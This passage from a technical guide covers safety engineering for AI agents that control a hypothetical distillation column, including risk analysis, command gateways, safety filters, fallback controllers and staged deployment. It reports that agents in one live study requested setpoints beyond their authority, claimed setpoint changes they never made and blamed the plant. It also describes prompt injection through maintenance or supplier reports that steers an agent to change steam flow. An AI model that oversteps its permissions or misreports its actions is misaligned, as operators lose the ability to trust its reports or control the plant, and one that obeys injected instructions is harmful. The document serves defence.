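| Agent, with a separate alarm and proven response | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0003 | 1.7% | SIL 1 |
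| Agent causes only 0.1 demands a year, no credit for the alarm | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.5% | SIL 2 |
| Agent causes one demand a year, no credit for the alarm | 1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05% | SIL 3 |

Restoring the alarm helps more than making the agent three times as reliable. The alarm would need its own pressure transmitter, a written response, and drills showing that operators can finish that response before the pressure reaches the limit. The last row shows how much the requirement depends on the guess about the agent, since any rate above 0.5 demands a year raises it to SIL 3.

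The company's limit on accidents is 600 times stricter than the rate at which the agent breaks even, which is 0.7 accidents per million decisions. Without any safety function, the agent would cause about 0.17 accidents per million decisions, which is already below the break-even rate.

### What an ordinary control system may claim

The figure of 0.1 failures a year for the steam control is a convention. IEC 61511 does not allow a plant to assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years. Companies usually round this to once in 10 years.

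Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of a committee working on the standard, concedes that the figure is pessimistic for most control loops. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, which is more than most plants see. He defends it partly because plants often change loops or switch them to manual without a formal review. The limit is also the boundary of SIL 1 for a controller that runs continuously, so a company that claims a better rate has to design, test and document the controller as a safety system.

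The limit is therefore the best rate a plant may assume for ordinary control. An agent doesn't automatically qualify for it, so a plant may have to assume a worse rate, as in the example.

An ordinary control system can also serve as a safeguard, for instance by raising an alarm or cutting the steam when pressure rises. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition of the standard lets a plant claim that such a safeguard makes an accident at most ten times less likely. The control system may fill at most two roles in one accident sequence, either as the cause and one safeguard, or as two safeguards when something else is the cause. Marszal says detailed calculations support this limit, because two safeguards that share only the control system's processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but adding a third cannot raise this to 1,000.

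The rule matters for the column because the agent's commands pass through the distributed control system (DCS). Suppose the engineers restore the alarm and also program the DCS to cut the steam at high pressure. Only one of these measures counts, because the DCS already has a role in the cause. The safety function may therefore still fail on no more than 1.7% of demands, which requires SIL 1. Counting both would give 0.00003 accidents a year, and the function could then fail on 17% of demands, a requirement less strict than SIL 1.

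### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying probabilities works only if the safeguards fail independently of each other and of the initiating event. The UK's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) treats this as a basic rule of layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

Even a small overlap can invalidate the calculation. Suppose a pressure transmitter that reads too low causes one in five of the agent's 0.3 demands a year. If the SIS uses the same transmitter, it will miss all of these demands, and so fail on just over 20% of demands instead of 0.17%. The column will then have about 0.0006 accidents a year, 120 times the limit. IEC restricts such sharing and requires an analysis of the overall risk before a plant uses one device for both control and safety.

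Separate transmitters aren't always enough, since deposits can plug two at once. A backup controller doesn't count as a second safeguard either. In many distributed control systems, it takes over only when the system detects a fault in the main controller, so an undetected fault can defeat both.

With an agent, engineers also have to look for shared networks and shared models. An alarm that travels over the same network as the agent's commands may not arrive if that network fails. An operator who relies on the agent's summary of the alarms isn't an independent safeguard, because a mistake in the summary misleads the operator too. The plant also can't count a reviewer as an independent safeguard if it is a second call to the same model. In Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment, when GPT-5 nano could make repeated decisions, the plant stopped in 11 of 20 scenarios with such a reviewer and in 9 without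 one. Each scenario was run only once, so the difference could be chance.

The 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, which involved no AI, shows how several safeguards can fail together when they depend on the same part. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, describes how petrol was flowing into a tank that could hold six million litres. At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December, the tank's level gauge stuck. The tank had three high-level alarms, but all of them used that gauge, so none could sound.

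A separate switch should have closed the valves when the petrol rose too high. It didn't work because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the installers had left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded just after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the neighbouring industrial estate would have been much busier on a weekday.

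If an analyst had credited each of the three alarms with a factor of ten in a LOPA, the result would have been a thousandfold reduction in risk, but the alarms gave no reduction when the gauge was the cause. The switch was nominally independent, but nobody at the depot knew that it needed the padlock. The control screen also had an emergency stop button that nobody had connected.

The depot's gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, equivalent to about 50 times a year, which is far more than any standard failure rate. A stuck gauge is dangerous only while the tank is filling, but a study that assumed 0.1 failures a year would still have been far too optimistic. Staff often freed the gauge without recording the fault, so managers didn't know how often it stuck.

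An agent making a decision every half hour could have made five between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing. With only the gauge to go by, it would have had little reason to stop the flow. It could have noticed the problem by comparing the level with the amount of petrol coming in, and later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the two didn't match. But to make that comparison, the agent would have needed a direct reading of the flow in that pipeline, which the supervisors did not have.

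### Whether an agent can have a failure rate

The weakest figure in the column's LOPA is the 0.3 demands a year. One defence of using such a figure is that LOPA already includes a failure rate for human operators. Nobody can analyse everything an operator might do, yet analysts assume that the operator misses one alarm in ten. A plant could treat the agent the same way, by counting its dangerous commands and adding a margin for uncertainty.

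An agent's failures aren't random in the way that valve failures are. Valves wear out at a rate that engineers can estimate from thousands of similar valves. An agent may handle a situation correctly every time until a particular combination of inputs exposes a flaw, and then fail whenever that combination returns. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often the plant produces those inputs, which nobody knows in advance. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, whereas human operators make different ones. *Agent Manufacturing* points out that functional safety standards assume control logic that engineers can analyse exhaustively, which they cannot do with a large model. The IEC acknowledges that even in conventional safety systems, engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively.

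*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that reliability requires predictable failures as well as good average performance. The nuclear industry, for example, models each way a plant can fail and estimates its probability. Doing the same for an agent would require a well-understood and bounded list of failure modes, which the HAZOP above only begins.

Counting demands is also slow. To show with 95% confidence that the column agent causes fewer than 0.3 demands a year, the plant would have to run it for ten years without one. A new model, prompt or set of tools could change the rate, so the plant would then have to restart the count. Ten identical columns could produce the same evidence in a year, but only if they faced the full range of conditions. The learned controller's four years at Yokkaichi could at best support a claim of fewer than about 0.75 demands a year, a rate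 that would require SIL 3 in the column's LOPA.

Simulations produce results faster, but they don't directly give a yearly failure rate. Alhazmi's agents let the simulated plant trip in 3 of 156 runs. To estimate a yearly rate from that, an engineer would need to know how often each disturbance occurs in a real plant, and whether the 13 scenarios included the ones that matter. Henkel and colleagues call for evaluations closer to real deployment that cover failure modes as well as task performance.

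On this evidence, a plant can't justify claiming a low failure rate for a language-model agent with a wide choice of actions. It might eventually be able to for a learned controller with a frozen policy that sets a single value, if conditions stay within those the controller has already met. Until then, it is safer to assume that the agent will at some point send the worst command it is allowed to send, at the worst moment. If engineers can show that even this command wouldn't raise the pressure to a dangerous level, the agent's failure rate no longer matters for that accident. If they can't, they should narrow the envelope or strengthen the safeguards, whose failure rates are better known.

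### The accident record

No study or company account discussed so far describes an agent causing an accident or near miss in a working plant. The closest case is Yokkaichi, where some of the controller's moves worried operators but caused no reported harm. The known failures, such as one of Alhazmi's agents draining a vessel, happened in simulation.

This is weak evidence about safety. Few agents run live processes, companies have little reason to publish near misses, and an investigator might record an agent's mistake as a control failure. Even if 100 agents each ran for a year without an accident, we could conclude only that the accident rate was below about 0.03 a year per agent, 6,000 times the column's limit. Plants would learn more by recording and sharing demands on the safety system, which are much more frequent than accidents.

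### An analysis without failure rates

Engineers who reject failure rates for agents can instead use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), STPA can find hazards even when each component is working "as designed", such as the two agents that together raise the column's pressure.

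The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. For the column, the loss is injury from a release of vapour, and the hazard is more vapour than the condenser can handle. The team then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The column agent commands the flow controller, and the cooling-water agent commands another valve. Operators can overrule both agents, and engineers set both agents' goals and limits.

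Next, the team looks for unsafe control actions, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines as commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) covers commands that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. For example, if the agent adds steam while cooling water is low, the action is unsafe even if the amount is within the envelope.

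The last step is to explain why the agent might do this. STPA focuses particularly on the process model, the controller's internal picture of the plant. The column agent's process model might show the condenser as clean because the maintenance database contains a work order for cleaning it, although the technicians postponed the job. An agent's process model can also diverge from its instructions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives the example of an agent that screens conversations for bomb threats and shifts from using the terms its controllers chose to using patterns it has found itself.

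Each explanation leads to a constraint that engineers can build and test. For instance, software outside the column agent could block any increase in steam unless live readings show enough cooling water and a safe pressure. Another rule could stop the cooling-water agent from reducing the flow while the column needs it. Engineers would not get either rule from a LOPA that recorded the agent only as "0.3 demands a year".

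STPA is laborious, though, and the result depends on what the team thinks to include. Language models can help to work through the checklist, but a plant shouldn't rely on the model that runs the column to find the hazards of doing so. STPA also doesn't show how reliable a safeguard has to be. To choose between a SIL 1 and a SIL 2 safety function, the column's owners would still need LOPA, with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the agent's reliability.

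## Limiting and securing what the agent can do

If engineers have to assume that the agent will at some point send the worst command its limits allow, they need a reliable way to enforce those limits. Plants can do this with a command gateway, which is software outside the agent that checks each command before it reaches the equipment. Instructions in a prompt aren't enough, because a language model can fail to follow them and a learned controller has no prompt.

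### One command, from agent to valve

At 14:00, the hypothetical column agent asks for 10.3 tonnes of steam an hour, up from 10. The request goes to a gateway on a separate computer, which applies fixed rules in order:

| Check | Rule for the column | A request that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The column agent signed the request with its own digital key within the last minute | An old request that somebody has copied and sent again |
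| Permitted function | Set this column's steam flow, and nothing else | Reducing the feed |
| Range | 8 to 12 tonnes an hour | 14 tonnes |
| Rate of change | At most 0.3 tonnes per decision, and one decision per half hour | 10 to 11 tonnes in one step |
| Plant state | Cooling water is flowing, the pressure is below its limit, and no operator has changed the steam in the last hour | More steam while the condenser is short of cooling |
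| Logging | The gateway has stored the request and the readings behind it | Any request while the log is unavailable |

If the request passes, the gateway writes 10.3 to the distributed control system (DCS), reads the setpoint back and logs the result. If it fails, the steam stays at 10 and the agent receives the reason. The gateway should refuse a request for 14 tonnes rather than trim it to 12. Such a request suggests that the agent has misread the plant, so 12 tonnes might be wrong too.

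These controls work only if the agent has no other route to the valve. The DCS must accept steam setpoints only from the gateway and the operators, and the agent must not be able to edit the gateway's rules or its log. Köhle and colleagues offered their model only the functions that were physically possible at that moment. This can prevent some mistakes, but a plant still has to check what the model sends back.

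*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued in May 2026 with agencies from four other countries, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and denying access to any agent that isn't in a trusted register. It also recommends checking permissions at every request. If software checks them only at start-up, an agent can keep using a permission that no longer applies.

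The rate limit slows down a faulty agent. An agent that kept increasing the steam would need seven decisions, of at most 0.3 tonnes each, to go from 10 tonnes to the ceiling of 12, and the last would come three hours after the first. Without the rule of one decision per half hour, it could send all seven within seconds. The delay helps only if somebody notices the drift in time. A pressure alarm or an online analyser might reveal it, but a laboratory test every eight hours could come too late. The gateway could therefore also cap the total change, for example at 1 tonne per shift, until an operator agrees to more.

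These limits can cost the plant money when the feed changes. If a change of feed doubled the impurity from 0.8% to 1.6% at 10 tonnes of steam, an unrestricted agent could raise the steam straight to 10.7 tonnes and bring the product back under 1%. With the rate limit, the product would still fail at 10.3 and 10.6 tonnes and pass only at 10.9, so the plant would lose two half hours of product, or €1,000. One such change a week would cost €52,000 a year, nearly as much as the €61,320 the agent was expected to earn. It would be better to have a conventional controller adjust the steam whenever the feed changes and leave the agent to make small corrections.

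Joo and Kim used a gateway of this kind on their air-drying plant. For each command, it checked whether the agent was allowed to use the setpoint in that run, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently written to the plant. It then limited the size of each step, the change per hour and the total change, and required a wait between changes. Over 14 live runs, it received 61 commands and refused 25. Fifteen named a setpoint that wasn't allowed in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step.

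Some of the refusals were harmless, since Joo and Kim hadn't told the agents which setpoint they could use or what its limits were. But 11 of the 15 forbidden requests were for the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's description, should be adjusted together with the air temperature. The agents were following good advice but exceeding their authority, so better knowledge of the plant wouldn't remove the need for a gateway.

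The gateway's log was also more reliable than the agents' reports. In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes that they hadn't made. In one run, an agent sent no commands for three hours and ten minutes but reported five changes during that time, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't changed, it blamed the plant.

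### Requiring evidence for a command

A gateway can also check the evidence behind a command. Vyas and Mercangöz tested a set of rules called ADMIT on their simulated reactor and distillation column. The agent has to submit each command with a record of the evidence and the hazard behind it. Fixed rules then check that the record is complete, that the evidence appears in a log built from live measurements, and that the agent has authority for that action in the plant's current condition. A diagnosis written by the language model doesn't count as evidence. To open the valve that releases gas from the reactor, for example, the agent has to cite pressure readings and provide a recovery plan.

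Under this last rule, if the hypothetical column's analyser were offline and the agent assumed an impurity of 0.5%, the gateway would block the agent from cutting the steam because it would have no measurement to cite.

With GPT-5 nano making repeated decisions, the simulated plant stopped in nine of 20 scenarios without extra checks and in five with the ADMIT rules. It also stopped in five with a different method, which simulated the effects of each action over the next 30 minutes. When a 30-minute projection was added to the ADMIT rules, it stopped in six. Each scenario ran only once, so a difference of one means little. The fixed ADMIT rules did about as well as the simulation.

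They did so even though the simulation had the unrealistic advantage of using an exact copy of the plant, including its true state. A real plant's model would be less accurate. A thirty-minute projection can also be too short. In the scenario with the faulty reactor pressure sensor, the plant took about three hours to shut down, so a projection made soon after the fault would have shown nothing wrong.

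*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial AI advisers, similarly evaluates proposed actions based on the evidence, the operating context, the level of authority and the physical state of the plant. A good result can support a safety review but isn't approval to deploy the system. Gateway rules call for the same caution because they can reliably enforce a bad policy if engineers have written one.

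### Limits that move with the plant

A fixed steam limit low enough for a clogged condenser would waste capacity whenever the condenser was clean. A state-dependent filter avoids this by recalculating the limit from the plant's current condition.

Engineers first define a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is zero or more when the plant is safe. For the column, h can be the distance to the pressure limit. If u is the steam flow, the filter solves this problem:

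choose the u closest to the agent's request, subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and α (alpha) is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. If there is always a permitted command that meets this condition, h is called a control barrier function. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the filter in this form and states the guarantee that a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

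Suppose the column's pressure limit is 5 bar, a little below the pressure at which the safety instrumented system (SIS) cuts off the steam. The steam is at 11.8 tonnes an hour when the condenser starts to clog. It can now handle the vapour from only 10 tonnes, and each tonne above that raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute. The pressure has reached 4.8 bar, α is 0.5 per minute, and the agent asks for 12 tonnes. This is a change of only 0.2 tonnes, so it passes the rate limit. The filter calculates:

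h = 5 − 4.8 = 0.2 bar

dh/dt = −0.1 × (u − 10)

−0.1 × (u − 10) ≥ −0.5 × 0.2

u ≤ 11

The filter therefore cuts the request from 12 tonnes to 11. The steam drops by 0.8 tonnes at once, so the limit of 0.3 tonnes per decision has to apply to the agent but not to the filter. At other pressures, the same formula gives:

| Pressure (bar) | Most steam the filter allows (tonnes an hour) |
|---|---|
| 4.6 or less | 12, the normal ceiling |
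| 4.8 | 11 |
| 4.9 | 10.5 |
| 5.0 | 10 |
| 5.1 | 9.5, which brings the pressure down |

A higher α lets the plant use more of its range but leaves less time to correct an error. At 4.8 bar, the filter would have allowed the full 12 tonnes with α at 1, but only 10.2 tonnes with α at 0.1.

The filter has to run more often than the agent makes decisions. At 11 tonnes of steam, the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute and reaches its limit in two minutes, so the filter has to keep recalculating how much steam to allow, lowering it as the pressure rises. With this α, it needs to run at least every two minutes, and in practice it should run every few seconds. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a version for computers that act at intervals, which requires the predicted state at the next step to be safe. If the column held each command for the full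 half hour, that version would allow only about 10.07 tonnes at 4.8 bar.

### When the pressure model is wrong

The guarantee assumes that the model matches the column, which it may not. Suppose the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a minute for each extra tonne, twice as fast as the filter assumes. If the filter runs every two minutes, it allows 11 tonnes at 4.8 bar, and the pressure reaches 5.2 bar before the next check. A filter that ran every second would cut the steam quickly enough to keep the pressure below 5 bar, so frequent checks can make up for this kind of error.

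They can't make up for an error about the condenser's capacity. If the condenser can handle only 9 tonnes instead of 10, the filter still allows 10 tonnes at 5 bar, so the pressure keeps rising, passes the limit after about a minute and a half and settles at 5.2 bar. If the condenser can handle only 7 tonnes, even the minimum steam flow of 8 tonnes is too much, and the pressure rises until the SIS cuts off the steam. A pressure transmitter that reads 0.2 bar too low has a similar effect, because the filter would hold the reading at 5 bar while the true pressure was 5.2.

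Engineers can design the filter for a condenser with less capacity than they expect. If the filter were set for a capacity of 9 tonnes, it would start to restrict the steam at 4.4 bar instead of 4.6, and would allow only 10 tonnes at 4.8. The column would be less flexible on ordinary days but protected against an error of 1 tonne in the capacity estimate.

Delays cause another difficulty. In the example, a change in steam affects the pressure immediately, but a real column has to boil more liquid first, and the vapour has to reach the condenser. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the basic method works only if the command directly affects the rate at which the margin changes. Otherwise, there may be no command that makes any difference at that moment. More advanced versions look further ahead, but they need a more detailed model, which can also be wrong.

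A filter can also keep the plant safe but stop it from making acceptable product. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), adding a filter to a stable controller can make the system settle in an undesirable state. On the column, the agent might keep requesting 12 tonnes of steam to improve the purity while the filter held it near 10. The pressure would stay close to its limit and the product might stay outside its specification for hours, although both the agent and the filter were working as designed. The gateway should therefore raise an alarm when the filter keeps overriding the agent.

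### Switching to a simpler controller

A filter changes the agent's commands but leaves the agent in control. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control from the agent to a simpler controller that engineers already trust when the plant gets too close to a dangerous state. For the column, the simpler controller could be an ordinary pressure controller that reduces the steam. When nobody can verify the agent, the main advantage of this design is that engineers only have to verify the monitor and the simpler controller.

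The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the problem. Suppose the controller takes two minutes to bring the steam down, and the pressure keeps rising at the same rate during that time. With the clogged condenser and 12 tonnes of steam, the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a minute, so the monitor has to switch at 4.6 bar or below. With 11 tonnes, it can switch as late as 4.8 bar. A fixed switching point of 4.9 bar would be too late in both cases.

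Besides high pressure, the monitor should switch if the agent misses a decision, if two sensors disagree, if the filter has overridden the agent for several minutes, or if the plant enters a condition that engineers never tested. Repeated refusals are a useful warning. Joo and Kim ended a run after an agent that had reached its limit kept asking for changes and was refused five times in a row. Operators also need a button to make the switch at any time. CISA and its partners tell plants to set performance and safety thresholds for going back to control without AI.

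The simple controller should start from the current steam flow so that the handover doesn't cause a jump. Only a person should be able to return control to the agent. Otherwise, the agent could push the pressure up, lose control to the simple controller, regain it once the pressure fell, and push the pressure up again.

Simplex suits the column because a simple controller can keep it safe. It is harder to apply to an agent that rearranges a production line, where the only simple fallback may be to stop. Stopping is acceptable if the line can safely stand still, but stopping halfway through a chemical batch may be dangerous. If no safe fallback exists, the plant shouldn't let the agent act alone.

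### Keeping the safety system out of reach

The filter and the simple controller should reduce how often the SIS has to act, but they can't replace it. They will often run on the DCS or use its transmitters, so they may receive little or no credit as independent safeguards in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

The agent must not be able to change the pressure at which the SIS acts, bypass a safety function or reset the system after a trip. If it could, a single mistake might both cause high pressure and disable the protection against it, and an attacker who took over the agent could do the same. The best safeguard is to have no connection through which the agent could send commands to the SIS.

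Vyas and Mercangöz built this separation into their simulation. The conventional controllers produce a command, an agent can adjust it through a short list of permitted actions, and 11 protective functions can override the result. An agent cannot change these functions' limits or switch them off. The protective functions use the simulated plant's true state, so a false reading in the control system doesn't affect them. A real plant can't measure its true state perfectly, but separate transmitters serve the same purpose.

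A correct safety command can still fail if the equipment is faulty. In the simulation, a protective function can command a gas vent to open fully, but if a fault has cut the vent's capacity to 20%, too little gas may escape. Keeping the agent away from the SIS does not protect against such faults, so the plant still has to test its valves and vents.

Information from the SIS can be useful to the gateway. If technicians have bypassed the column's steam cut-off for a test, the hazard analysis no longer applies, and the gateway should suspend autonomous mode until they restore the cut-off. A link that can only send data out of the SIS would let the gateway detect the bypass without giving the agent any access to the SIS.

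### Defending against deliberate attack

A faulty agent makes mistakes at random or in particular conditions, but an attacker looks for the most harmful command available and the worst time to send it. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that AI models found their way through unfamiliar industrial systems and moved physical equipment within minutes in a laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen. Plants therefore shouldn't rely on their control systems being too obscure for an intruder to understand.

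| Weakness | Possible effect on the column | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads text from outside | A hidden instruction in a supplier's report persuades it to raise the steam | Keep document reading separate from control; require live measurements as evidence |
| Permissions are too broad | An attacker uses the agent to change other equipment or delete records | Allow one setpoint; issue keys that expire; keep the log out of reach |
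| A vendor has a permanent connection | An intruder at the vendor reaches the plant | Run the agent on site; open supervised connections only when needed |
| The agent trusts other software | A compromised maintenance tool falsely reports a clean condenser | Approve and check each tool; compare its reports with independent readings |

The first weakness, prompt injection, is specific to language models. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, a maintenance log or a manual. The model receives this text in the same prompt as its real instructions and may follow it. ASD's ACSC recommends checking all inputs and filtering out suspicious instructions, but says these controls only partly reduce the risk. A plant should therefore assume that some attacks will get through, and limit the damage they can do.

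One way to limit the harm from instructions hidden in maintenance reports is to divide the work. The model that reads the reports could have no access to the controls and pass on only fixed items, such as the date when technicians last cleaned the condenser. A hidden order to raise the steam would not fit into any of these items. A false date still would, so the gateway should also compare the cooling-water and pressure readings, which the wording of a report cannot change, before it allows more steam.

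An attacker can still cause losses without leaving the operating envelope. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the agent reduce the steam by 0.3 tonnes at every decision. The first cut, to 9.7 tonnes, leaves the impurity just under 1%. The second, to 9.4, raises it to about 1.2%, and from then on the column loses €500 of product every half hour, or €24,000 a day. All of these commands are within the range and the rate limit. To stop them, the gateway needs another rule, such as refusing any cut in steam while the measured impurity is above 0.9%.

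Excessive permissions make every other weakness worse. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. Somebody asks it to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both, although that person isn't authorized to delete the logs. Similarly, a plant technician who isn't authorized to change the steam could leave a note asking the agent to do it, and the DCS would record the change as a legitimate command from the agent.

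The column agent needs to read perhaps a dozen measurements and write one setpoint, but not to edit the plant's records, create other agents or change its own permissions. ASD's ACSC recommends replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job ends, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. CISA and its partners add that logs should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, so investigators can tell who or what sent a command.

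Vendor connections can bypass all of these controls. CISA and its partners note that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise plants to ask whether the product can work on site without one, where its models run and what software it contains. Operators should be able to switch off the AI features, and the contract should require the vendor to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A routine vendor update can also change how the agent behaves, so the plant should decide when to install it and keep the previous version available.

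ASD's ACSC also suggests using a second agent to check new tasks before the first carries them out. A hidden instruction that fools the first agent might well fool a second one based on the same model, so this check can supplement fixed rules but shouldn't replace them.

### Government advice and existing plants

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published voluntary principles specifically for AI in operational technology (OT). The principles advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to keep language models, which can produce plausible but false information, out of safety decisions. They also recommend pushing data out of the OT network for AI systems to use, so those systems don't need permanent access to the network.

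Pushing data out works well for an agent that gives advice, because the agent can receive the data outside the OT network and show its recommendation to an operator. An autonomous agent also has to send commands back. The plant can run the agent inside the OT network, which may rule out the largest models. Alternatively, the agent can leave its request in a buffer outside, and the gateway can collect it every half hour. All connections would then start from inside the OT network, so an intruder outside would have no open route to the controllers. The request could still be malicious, so the gateway would have to check it as usual.

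The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC covers agents in general and is more restrictive. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, starting with limited access and extending it as they gain experience. A person should approve any action where an error would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until methods for securing and testing agents mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

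This guidance is mainly about language-model agents in office and business IT systems, and it refers readers to the December principles for governing AI in OT. Some of its rules fit plants badly. It lists system resets among the actions that need approval, which makes sense for a company's servers, but approval protects a plant only if the process can safely wait for it. In the water-tank experiment by Le and Stadler, waiting ten minutes for approval could be far worse than an unnecessary reset.

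Some plants already let AI control equipment without a person approving each action. The learned controller at Yokkaichi has moved the valves of a distillation column for more than four years, and several such controllers now run part of the Fadhili gas plant. CISA and its partners advise plants to "limit active control", but they don't ask for a ban. Where AI is changing the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points at which a person can intervene. The rule-based limits and off switch at Yokkaichi broadly fit those recommendations, though both plants would be ignoring the advice if "limit" meant that a person must approve every move. As far as the companies' accounts show, neither plant uses a language model to make safety decisions.

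The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is harder to apply. The column at Yokkaichi produces butadiene, which is highly flammable, so a cautious reader might rule out using an agent there at all, even though operators can reverse a poor valve movement if they notice it in time. The more sensible test is how much harm the agent's worst permitted command could do with the safeguards in place.

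The record at Yokkaichi is good evidence that a narrow learned controller can work without approval for each action. It is weak evidence about security, because years without an incident may only mean that nobody has tried to attack it. It also does not support letting a language model act alone. Joo and Kim's live runs are closer to that case, but they took place in a test plant, and the gateway refused two in five of the agents' commands.

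On this evidence, the column's owners could let a learned controller set the steam by itself within the envelope once the hazard analysis supports it. They should start a language-model agent with a narrower range. The gateway might let the agent set the steam anywhere from 9.7 to 10.5 tonnes on its own and hold any setting outside that range for an operator's approval. If nine in ten of its decisions stayed within the range, the operator would review about five requests a day instead of 48.

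## Testing the agent and handing over in stages

A gateway and a narrow operating envelope limit the harm a bad command can do, but the column's owners also need to know how often the agent will send one. They can find out by giving it authority in stages, starting with tests in which its commands don't reach any equipment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide, describes a typical path from stored data and simulation to shadow mode and then a small live deployment. Full deployment comes only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the switch back to the old controller.

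A plan for the hypothetical column could have seven stages. The durations and thresholds here are only examples, and a plant with worse hazards would need stricter ones.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Missing inputs, software errors, odd requests in familiar situations | What the column would have done after a different command | A year of records, with an explanation for every large disagreement with the operators |
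| Simulation with injected faults | Likely consequences of commands, including dangerous ones | Faults nobody modelled, errors in the simulator | No dangerous response in 3,000 varied faults, and lower costs than existing control |
| Shadow mode | Late, missing or wrong live data | How the column would have responded | Three months, including a change of feed, with a valid request at 99% of decisions |
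| Advisory mode | Results of the advice that operators accept | Results of the advice they reject | Three months, with a review of every rejection |
| Approval mode | Faults between the request and the valve | How the agent would do without a reviewer | Three months, with reviewers catching nearly all planted errors and every switch to the fallback working |
| Autonomous mode on one column | Real savings, rate of ordinary errors | Risk of rare accidents | A year, with a fair comparison against operators and no unexplained demand on the safety system |
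| Wider use | Interactions between agents | Conditions that no unit has met | A separate decision for each new unit |

### Past data and simulated faults

In a replay, software gives the agent the column's old measurements one half hour at a time and records its decisions. A language model that takes twenty seconds per decision can work through a year of records in about four days. The agent must receive only what people knew at the time, because a maintenance note written on Tuesday might explain Monday's strange pressure reading. If engineers use the replay to choose the best of several agents, they should test the winner again on fresh records, since part of its lead was probably luck.

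*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes a replay of past production batches. At each step, the software reads the plant's state from the log, calculates what the controller would recommend, and moves on to the next recorded state. That state resulted from what the plant actually did, so the replay can't show where the controller's own action would have led. The method estimates this with a forecast from the controller's own model. If the model is wrong, it can produce bad recommendations and also predict that they will work.

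Old records also contain only the conditions that occurred, which the German chemical company Evonik says are only a fraction of a plant's possible states. Its engineers therefore simulated more than a million operating scenarios to train the models that now advise operators at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium.

Engineers should simulate faults from the hazard analysis, such as a stuck analyser, a clogged condenser, a lost confirmation, or a cooling failure just after the agent decides. They should vary each fault's severity and start time, and include the gateway and the fallback in the test. They also need runs with no fault, because Alhazmi's agents often intervened when they should have done nothing.

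Good results in simulation may not carry over to the plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Germany. Its developers had calibrated the simulator with real data, and the simulated totals for electricity and gas over two days were within 6% of the measured ones. In 90 simulated days, the controller's operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the existing rule-based control. In three days on the real network, its costs were 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 for the rule-based control. The learned controller also let the supply temperature fall 3.5°C below its target, compared with 1.1°C under the rule-based control.

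Three days is too short to measure the difference precisely, but the simulation would have been a poor basis for installing the controller. In simulation as well as in the factory, the controller left one of the two combined heat and power units switched off and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging. Engineers can sometimes find such problems before a live test by looking at how a controller earns its score.

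### What shadow mode leaves out

Shadow mode connects the agent to live data for the first time. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to language-model agents for smaller companies, calls it the most important discipline in a 90-day pilot, because it exposes missing data, fragile connections between systems and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing. On the column, engineers might find that the analyser's readings arrive 20 minutes late, or that operators mentally correct a gauge they know reads low.

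Shadow mode can't show how the column would have responded to the agent, because the column is responding to the operator. Suppose the agent wrongly cuts the steam by 0.3 tonnes whenever the measured impurity is below 1%. The operator holds the steam at 10 tonnes and the impurity stays at 0.8%, so the agent proposes 9.7 tonnes every half hour. Each proposal looks sensible in the log, since 9.7 tonnes would leave the impurity just under 1%. In live use, the agent would make that cut, read 0.985%, and cut again to 9.4 tonnes, which would spoil the product.

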